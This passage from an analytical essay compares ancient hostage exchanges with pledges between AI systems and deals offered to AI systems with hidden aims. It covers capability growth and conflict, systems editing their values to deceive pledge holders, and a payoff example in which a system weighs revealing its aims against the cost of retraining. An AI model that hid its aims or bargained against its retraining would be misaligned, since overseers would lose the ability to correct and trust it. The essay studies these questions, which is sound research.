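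Some of the leads were also too small to mean much. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. The order can also depend on the subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Astra trails 164 to 167 in software engineering. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index.

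The gaps are wider outside the leading American companies. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. It also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months and 8 points on its index behind the best closed models since January 2026. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete. If that still holds, the best closed models can complete tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models can.

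None of this measures bargaining power directly. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that topped the index. A developer's power also depends on its chips, money, security and government support. A company with the second-best model could have the most to offer or the least to fear if talks failed.

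The scores are decent evidence that no developer has kept a long technical lead since GPT-4. For now, they fit the peer position better than the dominant one, but we cannot infer from them whether the next lead will be as short.

### When one system grows faster

Suppose two AI systems start out equal, and one doubles in capability every four months and the other every six. After a year the first has grown eightfold and the second fourfold, so the first is twice as capable. The table assumes that each system's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of their combined capability, and that the faster system pledged a quarter of its original capability and never added to the pledge.

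| Time | Faster system | Slower system | Ratio | Faster system's chance of winning | Pledge as share of faster system's capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 year | 8 | 4 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 3.1% |
| 2 years | 64 | 16 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 3 years | 512 | 64 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 0.05% |

A four-month doubling time is plausible. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which at 5 points per doubling is one doubling about every 4.3 months. The lasting difference between the two systems is hypothetical, and the frequent changes at the top of the index are some evidence against it.

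The slower system has a reason to act early, as in Fearon's account of preventive war. This problem remains even if both sides know everything relevant and can divide what they are disputing, as noted in a reply published with the Effective Altruism Foundation's version of Clifton's agenda.

With the stakes of 10 and the war cost of 2 from the earlier model of shifting power, the slower system would get 3 on average by fighting at once. After a year, the faster system could demand about 87 per cent, leaving the slower one about 1.3. Even if the slower system held everything in dispute for that first year, gaining another 1, it would do worse by waiting. To make an even division of 5 each believable, the faster system would have to give a pledge whose expected loss was at least 3.7 after one year and 5 after two.

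The last column of the table shows that a fixed pledge of computing power would not do this for long. Antiochus III had to replace most of his hostages every three years, but these two systems would have to renew their pledges every few months. The faster one would have less reason to agree each time.

A 2 to 1 lead would not amount to dominance, however. Perseus had about three times as many soldiers as Genthius and still gave him hostages, because he needed Genthius as an ally and Genthius could stay out of the war. The faster system in the example would pass a 3 to 1 lead after about 19 months. Even then, it might keep exchanging pledges with the slower one as long as it needed something it could not take by force.

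### Where hostages are a poor guide

AI systems may not care about rank. If they don't, a strong system wouldn't refuse to give a pledge just because doing so looked submissive, and it wouldn't want to display the pledges it received. Rank would then no longer help explain who gives pledges, and the remaining explanations would be bargaining power and the order in which the two sides keep their promises.

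That indifference is only an assumption. Clifton expects that people may direct how some systems bargain, and that others may pick up human habits from training. People often refuse an unfair share of money even when refusing leaves them with nothing, and systems trained on human behaviour might do the same. Governments and companies also care about prestige, so a system acting for them might have to take it into account.

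A second difference is that an AI system might be able to change what it values, whereas a king could not decide to stop loving his daughter. Clifton discusses a proposal called surrogate goals, in which a system adopts an additional goal that has no real value to it, so that others will threaten that goal and do no real harm if they carry out the threat. The same ability would worry the holder of a pledge, because a system could give up something it valued and then edit itself so that it no longer minded the loss.

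In the Social War, Pompaedius handed over two slave babies as hostages, dressed as his sons. The holder of an AI system's pledge could be similarly deceived about what the system values, so the holder would do better with something that every goal requires, such as computing power, than with something valuable for only one goal.

It may also be unclear whom an AI system's promise binds. King Ping's exchange failed after his death, when his grandson inherited a guarantee he had not made. Developers release new models every few months, and a new model may not share the old one's goals. A promise would probably last longer if the developer made it and put up its own property as security.

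### Human promises to AI systems

Humans may need to make promises to AI systems before the systems need to make any to each other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed giving AI systems the legal right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed offering payment to AI systems with hidden aims if they reveal those aims or work on safety.

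In such a deal, the stronger side's promise is the one in doubt, because a developer can retrain the system, delete it or remove any trace of the promise. At present the system could not sue, and it might be unable to tell a real offer from a scenario developers invented as a test.

Suppose a system expects to be retrained if it reveals its aims, and counts retraining as a loss of 6 and the promised payment as a gain of 10. It should reveal them only if it thinks the chance of being paid is above 60 per cent. A developer that wants the information therefore has a reason to offer security for the payment, even though it has nearly all the power.

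The closest historical case is Antigonus's deal with the Gauls, who could have gone home before the battle. An AI system with a hidden aim can likewise turn down a deal and stay silent, but this is a real alternative only while the developer cannot find the aim by inspection. If developers learned to detect such aims reliably, they would have no more reason to offer a pledge than a dominant AI system would.

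Genthius and Cleomenes both went to war before their allies had paid in full. A system that reveals its aims cannot take the information back, so it would be safer if the developer first paid the money to independent trustees who had a legal duty to spend it as agreed. The terms would also have to define a breach and name an outsider to judge it. Without such a judge, Athens could decide for itself that it had not wronged Oropus and keep the town's hostages.

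If AI systems later became stronger than the people who had bargained with them, the systems' promises would become the doubtful ones. The reasoning about shifting power suggests that people should ask for pledges while they can still refuse a deal, and should choose ones that will keep their value as the systems grow stronger.
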